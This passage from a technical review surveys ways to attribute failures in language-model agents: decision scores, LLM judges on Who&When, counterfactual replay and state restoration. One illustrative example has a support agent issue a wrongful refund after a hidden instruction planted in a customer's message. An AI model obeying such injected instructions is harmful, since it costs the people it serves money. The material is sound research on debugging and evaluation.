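Scores that count how often something accompanies failure can also mislead because they depend on which runs the auditor happens to have. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) gives an example from a collection of attacks on AI agents. A response from an online service was the route for 84.6 per cent of the tasks and 84.9 per cent of the successful attacks. The second figure alone would make such responses look especially dangerous. After adjusting for other differences, Pakhomov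 and Nijkamp found an odds ratio of 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data do not show whether the route made any difference. They argue that anyone who blames an agent's failure on something in its history should change that part and run the agent again, or use a method that others have validated in this way.

### Shortlisting decisions and testing them

The obvious compromise is to use a score to choose a few decisions and a causal test to check them:

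1. Score every decision in the run and keep the highest, for example the top tenth.
2. Replace each of these decisions with an alternative and let the run continue several times.
3. Repeat the original decision the same number of times as a control, and compare the success rates.
4. If no single decision makes a difference, test pairs.

In a session with 59 actions, a shortlist of the top tenth contains six actions. Running five continuations for each replacement and five for each control takes 60 reruns for the shortlist, compared with 590 for all 59 actions. The reduction is larger when testing pairs of actions, since six actions form 15 pairs and 59 form 1,711.

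The control matters because agents sometimes succeed on a second attempt without any correction. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs from a random step with the original action, 27.7 per cent succeeded. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if at least one of several replacements turns failure into success. If the agent recovers by chance 28 per cent of the time, a step tested with five useless replacements would still count as responsible about 80 per cent of the time.

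A longer shortlist finds more corrections that work. In *ReplayRCA*, the corrections from the best single model led to success in 55.8 per cent of continuations. Taking the most successful of the 13 models' corrections for each run would have raised this to 72.3 per cent, though partly by selecting lucky results. In five of the 62 runs, no model's correction ever worked. Sometimes there may be no single decision to find. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that only 11.1 per cent of failures on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, have a decisive step that replay can verify. Failing to find a decisive step therefore doesn't prove that the shortlist was bad.

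But the shortlist can omit a cause, as in the late delivery example. If the auditor tests only the decision with the largest gap, they will rule out charging and finish without finding a cause, even if the right corridor was clear. The procedure also misses joint causes when one of the decisions has a low score, and mistakes that don't show up in the agent's own values. With fault localisation, it misses any state that the test runs never reached, because Pouget and colleagues give those states the lowest possible score.

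Adding the steps where expected reward fell most to the shortlist would catch some of these causes. In the late delivery, expected reward fell from 0.9 to 0 when the robot went left, so the corridor decision would be included. This works less well if the robot's value estimates are wrong. If they leave out the risk of a flat battery, expected reward falls only when the battery runs flat, some time after the robot decided not to charge.

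The auditor can also test some of the remaining decisions at random, but a small sample can leave several causes undetected. Suppose the auditor tests the six shortlisted decisions and 20 of the other 53, and finds no causes among the 20. At 95 per cent confidence, there could still be as many as five causes among the 53.

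## Finding the failing step by reading an agent's log

Testing even a shortlist of decisions means running the agent again. One way to avoid reruns is to give the log of a failed run to a language model, called a judge, and ask it to find the decisive error, roughly the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run. On the best-known benchmark, judges' accuracy rose from 14.2 per cent in the first study, in May 2025, to 52.7 per cent in October 2026. Accuracy here means agreement with people who read the same logs. The labelling procedure did not include correcting a step and rerunning the agents to check those people's answers.

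### What counts as a decisive error

The usual definition comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, who study systems in which several language-model agents take turns. Take a failed run, keep everything before step t, and replace the action at step t with a correct one. If the run now succeeds, the mistake at step t is decisive. If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts:

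t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ with step t corrected) = 0 }

Here τ is the recorded run, and Z is 1 for failure and 0 for success.

This is close to the but-for test but narrower. A decisive error must be a single step, even though a but-for cause can be a set of decisions, and any later but-for causes don't count. The step must also be a mistake. If the right-hand corridor was clear, the courier robot's left turn was a but-for cause of the late parcel, but a judge reading the log would have no reason to call it an error.

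The definition also depends on what happens after the corrected step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness", so correcting one error removes later ones too. In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) let the agents continue from the corrected step, so the agents may repeat a later error. The difference matters when a run contains two unrelated errors and the agents would repeat the second.

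| What caused the failure | But-for cause | Decisive error, later steps made correct | Decisive error, agents continue by themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both errors were needed | Each error | First error | First error |
| Either error was enough | The pair | First error | None |

If later steps are made correct, the decisive error is the first error in both rows, so an engineer can't tell whether fixing it alone would be enough. If the agents continue by themselves, a run in the bottom row has no decisive error. Such runs may be common, since logs often contain many mistakes. In TRAIL, a dataset described in *CatchBench* (2026), people marked 841 errors in 148 logs, though not every error contributes to a failure.

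Researchers do not always apply the definition consistently. *DCFA* (2026) gives the example of an agent that returns incomplete search results, after which another agent invents the missing information. It calls the invention the decisive error and the poor search an upstream deviation. But if a complete search would have left nothing to invent, correcting the search would also have saved the run. Since the search came first, it would then be the decisive error under the definition. Calling the invention decisive makes sense if the aim is to judge which agent behaved worse.

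### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected 184 failed runs in a dataset called Who&When. The tasks are real-world questions from two existing test sets for AI assistants. In 126 of the runs, an algorithm assembled a team of agents for each question, and these logs have 5 to 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system of five agents, and their logs have up to 130 steps.

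Three experts divided the logs among themselves. For each log, the expert named one responsible agent and one step, gave a reason, and flagged the label if unsure. This happened in 15 to 30 per cent of cases. The three then discussed the uncertain labels until they agreed, and each checked some of another's work. In total this took about 84 hours.

The experts' written guideline differs from the formal definition. They had to choose the agent first and then the step, and if several agents had made mistakes, they had to choose the one whose mistake was most serious. A small early mistake can therefore be decisive under the definition but be passed over under the guideline in favor of a more serious later one. The experts also had to name an agent when none had made an obvious mistake.

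The researchers then tried three ways of prompting a judge:

- **All at once.** The judge reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step.** The judge reads the log from the start, one more step each time, and stops at the first step it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search.** The judge says which half of the log contains the error, then does the same with that half until one step is left.

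With GPT-4o as the judge, reading the whole log at once was best for identifying the agent at fault (53.5 per cent), and going step by step was best for identifying the failing step (14.2 per cent). The 14.2 per cent is an average across short and long logs, and across tests with and without the correct answer to the question. Choosing steps at random would have scored 11.6 per cent on the same average. Accuracy fell towards zero on logs of more than 90 steps. On the long logs, going step by step used about five times as many tokens as reading everything at once.

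### Better judges and better methods

The table shows how often later methods named the labelled step. The last column averages the results for short and long logs, weighted by how many of each are in the full dataset.

| Method | Short logs | Long logs | All logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random step | 19.1% | 4.2% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4o, step by step, without the answer (2025) | 15.3% | 8.8% | 13.2% |
| AgenTracer, 8 billion parameters, without the answer (2025) | 37.3% | 20.7% | 32.1% |
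| SOAP, 9 billion parameters (October 2026) | 47.6% | 34.5% | 43.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted directly (October 2026) | 46.0% | 39.3% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted directly (October 2026) | 52.4% | 35.7% | 47.1% |
| DeFA with GLM-5.2 (October 2026) | – | – | 52.7% |

Better models account for much of the improvement. The two rows for direct prompting come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which used judges with no special training or added components. The percentages in those rows correspond to only 63 short and 28 long logs, so a single long log changes the long-log score by 3.6 points. The differences among the top rows are therefore uncertain.

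The choice of method also affects the score, at least with some models. With GLM-5.2 as the judge, the step-by-step prompt scored 27.2 per cent and DeFA scored 52.7 per cent. DeFA's developers tested it with three models, none from OpenAI or Anthropic, so it is unclear how much it would improve the scores of judges that already do well with a plain prompt.

**Training on labelled failures.** AgenTracer created its own training data, more than 2,000 labelled failures from six multi-agent systems. For failed runs, it gave a language model the log and the correct solution, and the model proposed a small correction to each step in turn. The system then continued from the corrected step, and the first step whose correction led to success was labelled as the failing step. For successful runs, AgenTracer inserted an error at a random step and kept the run if it then failed.

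They used these labels to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning. Half the reward was for naming the right agent and half for coming close to the right step, with full credit for an exact match, 0.61 for being one step off and 0.14 for two. When the model did not have access to the correct answer, its step accuracy on the short logs rose from 5.6 per cent before training to 37.3 per cent after. Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model with no such training, scored 38.8 per cent. On long logs, the small model did slightly better than Claude, at 20.7 against 19.0 per cent. When the researchers fed the small model's diagnoses back to three agent systems over several attempts, the systems' performance improved by 4.8 to 14.2 per cent.

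**Graphs of how errors spread.** A mistake often becomes visible many steps after it occurs. DeFA, which Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, describe, traces these connections before choosing a step:

1. It links each step to the earlier ones it depends on, such as a tool's result to the request for it, or a calculation to the figure it uses.
2. A language model reads each part of the log, with summaries of the other parts, and lists suspicious steps.
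3. The model traces where each suspicious step got its information and whether later steps repeated, worsened or corrected the problem.
4. A final prompt asks whether a better action was possible at each candidate step and whether it would have saved the run.

In one Who&When log, an agent retrieves a table of films at step 12, another agent compares two rankings at step 16, and step 19 gives the answer as five shared films, when the correct answer is six. The table at step 12 contained the missing film, so DeFA identifies step 16 as the failing step, which matches the human label. Accuracy fell when Deng and colleagues removed the links showing how errors spread but kept the same candidates, so the links help. DeFA does not run the corrected version, so its final verdict depends on a judge's opinion about what would have happened.

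*CoLFA* (November 2026) follows a similar idea but reads less of the log, because it starts from the final result and works backwards through the hand-offs between agents. It beat the most accurate rival in each of its tests by 1.8 to 3.3 per cent and used 66 to 90 per cent fewer tokens.

**Scores learned from failed runs.** It is easier to record that a run failed than to label the step responsible. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, SOAP, that takes advantage of this by learning error scores from failed runs. An open model reads the runs and represents each step internally as a long list of numbers. Most steps in a failed run are ordinary, so the main patterns in these numbers describe ordinary behaviour. A step that fits a selected band of these patterns poorly gets a high error score S.

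The highest score often goes to a late step that merely inherited an earlier mistake. SOAP therefore gives each step extra credit for the scores of later steps that draw on it:

new score of step i = S(i) + γ × (weighted average of S over later steps)

The weights measure how much attention the model gives step i when it reads each later step, and γ is between 0 and 1. Suppose a wrong tool setting scores 4, a first retry scores 3 and a last retry scores 5. When the model reads the first retry, all of its attention goes to the wrong setting, the only earlier step. When it reads the last retry, 60 per cent goes to the wrong setting and 40 per cent to the first retry. The weighted average of the later scores for the wrong setting is (1 × 3 + 0.6 × 5) / 1.6 = 3.75. With γ at 0.5, the new scores are 5.9, 5.5 and 5, so the wrong setting ranks first.

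SOAP needs no step labels to learn its patterns, but the researchers used labels from a fifth of the logs (about 25 short and 12 long ones) to choose the band of patterns, the model layers to read, and γ. An engineer with a new kind of agent would have to label a few dozen runs or hope the old settings still work.

Zheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small open models used as judges. The classifiers found the labelled step far more often than the same models did when prompted. For one model with 7 billion parameters, the classifier found the step in 47.6 per cent of short logs, compared with 14.3 per cent for prompting. They conclude that the models' internal activity contains information about the error that is missing from their answers. This may be right, but the classifiers, unlike the prompted models, were trained on labelled Who&When logs,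 so they could have learned where labels usually fall. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* identifies the position of the labelled step as the main confound in this kind of test.

**Progress signals from post-training.** Another score requires no training for the task. Developers usually improve a language model by reinforcement learning after its initial training, and Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, compare the model before and after:

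A(s, a) = β log [ π_after(a | s) / π_before(a | s) ]

If reinforcement learning cut the probability of an action from 0.2 to 0.05, the action's score is β log 0.25, which is negative. The score provably equals the action's advantage if the later model is optimal for a training objective that penalises it, with strength β, for moving away from the earlier model. A step's score combines the scores of its tokens, for example by averaging them.

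On Who&When, this came close to the step accuracy of a method trained specifically for the task. But real models are only roughly optimal, and the researchers chose the best way of combining token scores for each application. The method also needs both versions of the model, and few companies release both. Like any advantage, the score can't identify a reasonable choice that happened to turn out badly.

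### Whether people agree on the step

If experts can't agree on the decisive step, a judge's disagreement with the label may not be a mistake. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently read 289 logs and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, 16.2 per cent were marked by all three experts, 27.8 per cent by two, and 56.1 per cent by only one. Some of the disagreement came from different ideas of how to do the task. For example, one reader may expect an agent to search the web first, while another sees nothing wrong with starting by writing code.

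According to In and colleagues, many failures have no single correct attribution, and earlier benchmarks made judges look worse than they are. But their experts could mark any number of steps and had no rule for choosing one, so the figures probably overstate disagreement about the earliest decisive step.

Agreement was higher when annotators had to choose one step. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), they reached 0.64 for the step and 0.72 for the agent before any discussion, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports 0.91 on a similar scale for customer-service tasks. Its annotators had suggestions from language models, which may have raised their agreement. On a set of 86 software-engineering failures, those suggestions matched the final label only 31 to 56 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

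Even if the judges agreed perfectly with the human labels, that would not show that correcting the step would have made the run succeed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp call for an executed counterfactual, and the human labels need that test as much as the judges' answers do.

### Labels that come from running the agent

AgenTracer's labels come from reruns, but the procedure tries correcting each step in order, stops at the first success, and does not control for lucky recoveries. If its systems recovered by luck as often as the uncorrected runs that Canale and Soulis restarted, useless corrections to the first three steps would produce at least one success 62 per cent of the time, and many labels would fall on too early a step.

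Who&When Pro, a much larger successor to Who&When, starts from successful runs instead. *ReCast* (2026) describes it as containing 12,326 runs in which a deliberately inserted error turned success into failure. This gives better evidence that the labelled step caused the failure, although an agent can also fail by chance when rerun with the error.

Both procedures favour failures with one decisive step. AgenTracer's leaves out a failed run if no single correction saves it, and Who&When Pro keeps a run only if a single error was enough to make it fail. High scores on such data are therefore weak evidence of how well a method handles failures with several causes. The scores may not carry over even to ordinary failures with one cause, because inserted errors seem much easier to find. With GLM-5.2 as the judge, the all-at-once prompt found 17.9 per cent of the errors in Who&When and 69.7 per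 cent in Deng and colleagues' sample from Who&When Pro. DeFA scored 52.7 per cent on Who&When and 80.3 per cent on the Who&When Pro sample.

In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that scores each step without seeing the others, so it cannot detect when an agent contradicts an earlier result. They tested it on the two Who&When Pro systems whose logs include the agent's reasoning. It found 100 per cent of the inserted errors in the first system and 95.2 per cent in the second. GPT-4.1 found 58.8 per cent in the first system when it read whole logs. The classifier may have succeeded because the wording of a faulty step reveals that the error was inserted, or because the step states the mistake plainly. Xu and Gao's tests don't separate these explanations.

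In the first system's logs, readers could also find the inserted error by looking for the last step with written reasoning, because the agent's reasoning stopped there in 310 of 311 runs. Judges that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored at least 99.7 per cent. When the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps without moving the error, the same judges' scores fell by between 31 and 99 points. The scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, fell by at most 9 points.

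The scoring rule can also mislead. On Aegis, a benchmark that asks for the set of faulty agents, blaming every agent scored 49.2 per cent on a measure that gives partial credit, and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0 per cent. When only an exactly correct set counted, blaming every agent scored 1.5 per cent and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7 per cent.

Xu and Gao also compared inserted errors with natural ones in a third benchmark, AFTraj. A classifier that saw only the words of the current turn found 65.7 per cent of the inserted errors and 20.0 per cent of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1 per cent of the inserted errors and 54.5 per cent of the natural ones. The two methods tied overall, but only because about two-thirds of the failures in the test were inserted. Part of the difference between inserted and natural errors may come from the tasks, since all the coding failures were inserted. Even so, an engineer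 choosing a judge for real incidents should compare candidates on natural failures, preferably from the same kind of agent.

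## Re-running a language-model agent from a changed step

An engineer can test a judge's answer by restarting the agent at the step the judge named and trying a different action there. Researchers call this replay, and it is an experiment in four parts:

1. Restore the agent and its surroundings to their state just before the step.
2. Replace the recorded action, or have the agent choose again.
3. Let the agent continue to the end, and repeat this several times, because its later choices are partly random.
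4. Restart from the same step with the original action the same number of times, and compare the success rates.

The fourth part is the control, which researchers often leave out. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) notes that later steps may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) reran 54 successful runs of three multi-agent systems, three times each with the same settings. At least one rerun failed in 39 cases.

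One run from the back-office simulation of Canale and Soulis shows what the control adds. The agent took 44 steps and failed because its email to a customer was missing or incomplete. Nine of the 13 models that diagnosed the run replaced the email at step 43. Seven of those nine corrections succeeded in all five continuations, whereas repeating the original email succeeded in one of five. Another model changed a refund amount at step 42, which lowered the success rate from three of five continuations with the original refund to none of five.

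### Causal Agent Replay

Shah's Causal Agent Replay, released in June 2026, offers five interventions on a step. After each one, the agent decides everything later for itself.

| Intervention | Example with the support agent that paid a wrongful refund |
|---|---|
| Redraw the action | The agent decides again whether to pay |
| Force an action | The agent refuses |
| Replace a tool's result | The order lookup returns a different order |
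| Edit the history | The customer's message no longer contains the hidden instruction |
| Change the model | Another model takes over from this step |

Attribution relies on the first of these, redrawing, which leaves the policy and everything before the step unchanged. Redrawing therefore measures how much the outcome depended on the choice the agent happened to make at that step. Let fₖ be the probability of failure when the agent chooses again at step k and at every later step. The recorded run failed, so the effect of redrawing step k is 1 − fₖ.

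The engineer has to estimate the failure rate fₖ from a limited number of reruns. Shah reports a Wilson interval for it, a confidence interval that works for proportions in small samples. If 3 of 10 reruns fail, for example, the 95 per cent interval runs from 11 to 60 per cent. For the effect, Shah uses a bootstrap interval, found by recalculating the effect on many random resamples of the results.

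### The latest-step rule

The size of these effects alone can't identify the cause, because redrawing an early step also redraws every later one. Suppose that after reading the hidden instruction, the support agent decides to pay in half of its runs. Redrawing that decision reduces the failure rate from 1 to 0.5. Redrawing the earlier order lookup also reduces it to 0.5, even if the lookup is identical every time, because the agent then makes the decision again. The two steps have the same effect, although the lookup didn't contribute to the failure.

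Shah's solution is to name the latest step where resampling still changes the result, meaning that the interval around the effect excludes zero. For the support agent, that step is the decision to pay, because issuing the refund follows from it.

The rule gives a less complete answer when a failure involves two errors. The table applies it to the two errors from the earlier Shapley value example. The agent makes each error with probability 0.3 whenever it chooses again.

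| What caused the failure | Effect of redrawing the first step | Effect of redrawing the second step | Step the rule names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both errors were needed | 0.91 | 0.70 | Second |
| Either error was enough | 0.49 | 0 | First |

In the top row, the first step has the larger effect because redrawing it also redraws the second. The two effects add up to 1.61, but the recorded actions raised the probability of failure by only 0.91 in total, so an engineer who wants to divide responsibility needs Shapley shares instead. Correcting either step would have prevented the failure, but the rule selects the second, while the usual definition of a decisive error selects the first.

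Which step the rule selects also depends on the number of reruns. Suppose redrawing some late step rescues the run one time in twenty. With 20 reruns, the interval will almost always include zero and the rule will select an earlier step, but with 1,000 the interval will exclude zero and the rule will select the late one. The engineer should therefore report the number of reruns, and preferably decide beforehand how small an effect is too small to matter.

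### Tests with planted causes

The cause of a real failure is rarely known, so Shah tested the method on two artificial causal models with known causes. In the first model, only the middle step of three affected the outcome. The rule correctly identified that step, and redrawing the last step had no significant effect. In the second model, the run failed only if two steps both went wrong. The estimated Shapley shares were 0.44 and 0.45 for those two steps and about 0 for a third, close to the exact values of 0.455, 0.455 and 0.

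These tests are small, and they show only that the estimates are correct when the agent fits the model and the replay works perfectly. They don't test whether an engineer can restore the state of a real agent accurately enough, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that Shah gives no figure for how often replayed actions match the originals. A test with planted causes in a real language-model agent, with dozens of steps and working tools, would be much stronger evidence.

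### Fresh noise and kept noise

A counterfactual keeps the noise of the recorded run, but a replay may resample some of it. For example, suppose an engineer restarts the courier robot just before it chose a corridor and leaves the obstacle in the left corridor. Half the time, the robot goes left and is late. Otherwise it goes right, where it meets an obstacle with probability 0.1 if blockages are independent. Its chance of being late is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55.

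Now suppose the simulator draws new blockages every time it restarts. The robot then has a 0.1 chance of being late whichever way it goes.

| What the engineer does | Chance of lateness, blockages kept | Chance of lateness, blockages redrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Redraws the choice of corridor | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| Makes the robot go left again (control) | 1 | 0.1 |
| Redraws the response to the obstacle | 1 | 1 |

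The latest-step rule selects the choice of corridor in both versions. This is reasonable when the blockages are kept, because choosing again gives the robot a chance of finding a clear corridor. When they are redrawn, the rule wrongly attributes bad luck to the choice, and the apparent effect is larger, at 0.9 compared with 0.45. Measured against the control, in which the robot goes left again, the effect is still 0.45 with the blockages kept but 0 with them redrawn, because going left again then does just as well as choosing again.

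For a language-model agent, the equivalent of the blockages might be a tool that fails at random or a website that changes. Software for saving and restoring an agent's state can fail to reproduce this noise without warning. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in an environment where tools failed at random, using a scripted agent with no language model. They saved 24 states and restored exact copies of them in programs that started with the original random seed. When tools failed 5 per cent of the time, 9 of the 24 restored runs differed from the original, and when tools failed 20 per cent of the time, 20 did.

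The saved states had not recorded the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored that position as well, every run matched. Comparing restored copies with one another would have missed the problem, because five copies restored from the same state all made the same mistake and so always agreed. Comparing final grades would have missed it too, because the scripted agent kept retrying until its tools worked, so the grades always matched. A language-model agent might respond to a failed tool by changing its plan, but the experiment did not test this.

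Even if a replay reproduces all the noise in the environment, it usually resamples the agent's later choices. It therefore estimates how runs like this one tend to end after the change, rather than how this run would have ended. Shah suggests using the same random numbers in the original and changed runs, but leaves this for later work because it is hard once the texts diverge. The tendency is often more useful to an engineer who wants to fix the agent, but it is only indirect evidence that a particular loss would not have happened.

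### Whether a successful repair reveals the cause

Redrawing can find only improvements the agent might have made by itself. Other methods have a language model write a better action, and treat the step as a cause if the run then succeeds. These methods tell the model that the run failed, and sometimes give it the right answer.

*CausalFlow* (May 2026) uses a model to write three small corrections for each step and counts the step as a cause of the failure if any of them works. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (43 per cent) across four benchmarks.

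| Benchmark | Failed runs | Repaired | How the paper determined the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 330 | 173 | Prediction |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 488 | 201 | Execution |
| SealQA Hard (difficult search questions) | 146 | 32 | Prediction |
| MedBrowseComp (medical research on the web) | 335 | 149 | Prediction |

On three of the four benchmarks, the method predicted the outcome of the corrected version instead of running it. (The paper's appendix lists GSM8K among the executed tasks, which contradicts its main text.) A manual audit of 30 repairs from each of the two web benchmarks supported 91 per cent on SealQA Hard and 86 per cent on MedBrowseComp. Even so, a predicted repair is a model's prediction of what would have happened, which is the same kind of evidence that a judge provides after reading a log.

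The model writing the corrections also received the correct answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Removing the answer made little difference on GSM8K and slightly improved the results on MBPP, but it lowered the repair rate by 6 percentage points on MedBrowseComp and by 21 on SealQA Hard. The repair rate on SealQA Hard was only 22 per cent with the answer included, so most of the repairs there may have depended on it.

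A repair that makes the agent succeed may not identify the step that caused the failure. If a correction puts the right answer into an agent's notes, the agent may succeed wherever the correction is made. The outcome does depend on the corrected step, compared with an alternative in which the agent is given the answer. But almost any step would pass such a test, so passing it is weak evidence of what went wrong. Preferring small edits, as *CausalFlow* does, helps only partly, because a single name or number can be the whole answer.

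Canale and Soulis restrict what a correction can convey. The diagnosing model is told that the run failed but not why, and may replace only one action. The simulation deletes or shortens any free text in that action, and the tools never repeat such text to the agent, so the model can't pass on instructions. But the model can still use information from later in the log that the agent didn't have at that step.

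Even a fair correction may work at several steps, so finding one that works doesn't mean the engineer has found where the problem began. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the amount could save the run. In their run with the faulty email, two models had the agent look up an order at step 34 instead. Three of five continuations then succeeded, compared with none when the agent repeated its original action.

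*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats each diagnosis as a hypothesis. It divides a failed run into attempts, starting a new one whenever the agents make a new plan. For each attempt, a language model suggests what went wrong and edits either the plan or an instruction from the coordinating agent to another agent. The system then runs three times from the edited step.

A hypothesis is validated if at least two of the three runs succeed. It is refuted if the agents follow the edit in at least two runs but make almost no extra progress. The table shows results for two sets of research questions, and most of the hardest questions are in the first two rows.

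| Tasks | Edits tested | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 15% | 4% | 14% | 67% |
| GAIA, mixed difficulty | 99 | 16% | 5% | 21% | 58% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 35% | 13% | 24% | 29% |

In one refuted case, the model had concluded that an agent could not find a data file. Its edit was an instruction to open the file, which the agent had already done, and the run failed again. A judge that only read the log would not have tested its conclusion by re-running the agent.

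Some results were inconclusive because an agent could not carry out the edited instruction. In one case, the edit told a browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a web page, but the agent had no tool for doing this. Ma and colleagues added one and improved how the agent handled PDF files. Three previously inconclusive cases then became solvable. Without these changes, better decisions by the coordinating agent could not have made those runs succeed.

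But "refuted" is too strong if either of two errors was enough to cause the failure. Correcting one would leave the other to cause it, so the method would wrongly clear the corrected error. The method may also wrongly blame an error it labels "validated", because Ma and colleagues compared the edited runs with the original failure, not with unedited restarts from the same point, and some of the edited runs may have succeeded by luck.

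Luan and colleagues give an example of such luck. A group of agents had to find how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023, but the web pages they retrieved did not contain the data. When the agents started over, they correctly answered 30 per cent but admitted relying on general historical patterns. The run counted as repaired although the original problem remained.

They also compared several ways of repairing 536 failed runs:

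| Method | Attempts allowed | Runs repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Restart from the last step | 1 | 1.3% |
| Restart from a random step | 1 | 3.7% |
| Start again from the beginning | 3 | 6.9% |
| Restart from a suspicious step, with advice about the problem | 1 | 20.2% |

The last method clearly does more than give the agents another try. But it both chooses the step and gives advice, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from finding the right step.

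Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, separates these two effects in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. For each of 30 failed runs, Zhang used a score to choose one of four steps and trial runs to choose the best replacement action there. With two of the three scores tested, the replacement raised the success rate by 8.5 percentage points compared with repeating the original action. But choosing the step by score was only 3.3 points better than choosing it at random, with an interval of −2.1 to 13.3, so the experiment did not show that the scores identified better steps to change.

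Besides repeating the original action, an engineer can control for this problem by making a similar correction at a different step. If that correction works equally well, the success of the first is no reason to blame the suspected step. *REFLECT*, which tests a suspected error by correcting it and replaying the run, includes both corrections at the wrong step and harmless placebo messages, according to Pakhomov and Nijkamp.

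### Redrawing single sentences of reasoning

Researchers have applied the same method to the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *Thought Anchors* repeatedly has the model regenerate one sentence and continue to a final answer. It then compares the answers that follow the original sentence with those that follow a replacement.

They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities of each answer in the two groups. It is 0 if the sentence makes no difference. If there are two possible answers, and the model gives one of them 80 per cent of the time after the original sentence and 50 per cent after a replacement, the divergence is 0.19.

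In two models, with 14 billion and 8 billion parameters, sentences that organise the reasoning, such as plans, had more influence than sentences that carry out calculations. The calculations could still be necessary, but re-running wouldn't show this if the model always gets a sum right and writes the same result again. Forcing an error into the sum would show whether the answer depends on it.

Resampling a sentence also resamples everything after it, so the confound behind Shah's rule arises here too. Reasoning is otherwise easier to replay than an agent's actions, because it involves no tools or databases and the engineer only has to restore the text.

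### Restoring the state

An ordinary log is rarely enough to restart an agent. Ma and colleagues could not use the published Who&When logs because these contain only messages. They had to rerun the tasks and save the system's state at every step, which took considerable engineering work even in the two frameworks they used.

Engineers also need to check that the restored state is correct. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) tried to reproduce 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulation of phone and web apps, by re-executing the agent's recorded code. They required the same printed output, database changes and test results. With the documented settings, 42 runs matched on all three. When they also reset the random number generator before each interaction, 68 did. Most of the difference came from trivial variations in the expiry times of login tokens. When they ignored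 printed output, the gap shrank from 26 runs to 4.

Two restored states could pass all of these checks and still differ. In one case, both methods produced matching output, databases and test results, but one gave the agent the same login token throughout, while the other gave it a new token each time. Liu and Lu then ran a short program that logged out and tried to use the first token. The app accepted the token in one version and rejected it in the other. An agent that continued from these two states could therefore get different results from the same action.

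### Random providers and tools that act on the world

*Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) lists several reasons why an agent's run may be impossible to reproduce, including random sampling by the model and changes in outside services. A company that uses a hosted model has little control over the sampling. Shah notes that even at temperature 0, the output can vary with how the provider groups requests from different customers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model, and none of the four responses they could compare matched the original, while all 34 matched on a system they controlled. Four comparisons are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that setting a seed does not guarantee the same output.

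Replay can avoid this problem for the steps before the change by feeding the agent the responses recorded in the original run. Luan and colleagues do this, and stop the replay if the agent makes a request that doesn't match the record. Their replays reproduced the original failure 81 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent when the agents started from the beginning. After the change, the model and tools must produce new responses. In one replay, Wikipedia rejected a request it had accepted in the original run, and the failure took a different form.

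Tools that act on the world are a more serious problem, because an engineer can't issue the same refund 20 times to see what happens. Shah uses imitation tools and excludes real tools with side effects. Imitation tools are adequate for checking whether the agent tries to pay, but they are less reliable if the outcome depends on how a customer or another company would react, because someone has to invent that reaction.

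Some causes lie inside a step. In 56 of 102 failures that people labelled for *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026), the problem arose between the language model and the tool, where a call can change after the model has written it. Causal Agent Replay does not detect such causes, because it treats the call as a single step. To find them, an engineer has to compare what the model wrote with what the tool received.

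### The cost of a reliable answer

Zhang's experiment gives an idea of how many reruns a precise answer needs. At each of 172 steps from 43 runs, Zhang tested the original action and four alternatives, with 16 continuations of each, then repeated the procedure with new random numbers. This took 27,520 continuations, or 160 per step. At that rate, testing every action in a 59-action coding session would take 9,440 continuations.

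Effect sizes estimated from the two halves of the experiment had a correlation of 0.74, but the rankings of the steps had a rank correlation of only 0.33. Rankings within a single run were more consistent, with a median of 0.6, although Zhang could calculate this for only 29 of the 43 runs. With 16 continuations per action, the effect was clearly different from zero at only 3 of the 172 steps. Many of the true effects may be close to zero, in which case their order is mostly chance, and an engineer should not rely much on a ranking of every step in a run.

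Zhang used a small model with 7 billion parameters. Canale and Soulis also used small models, and estimate that continuing each run with a leading model would take 10 to 100 times as much computing power. With a limited budget, an engineer will usually learn more by testing a few suspected steps many times, each with its own control, than by testing every step a few times.

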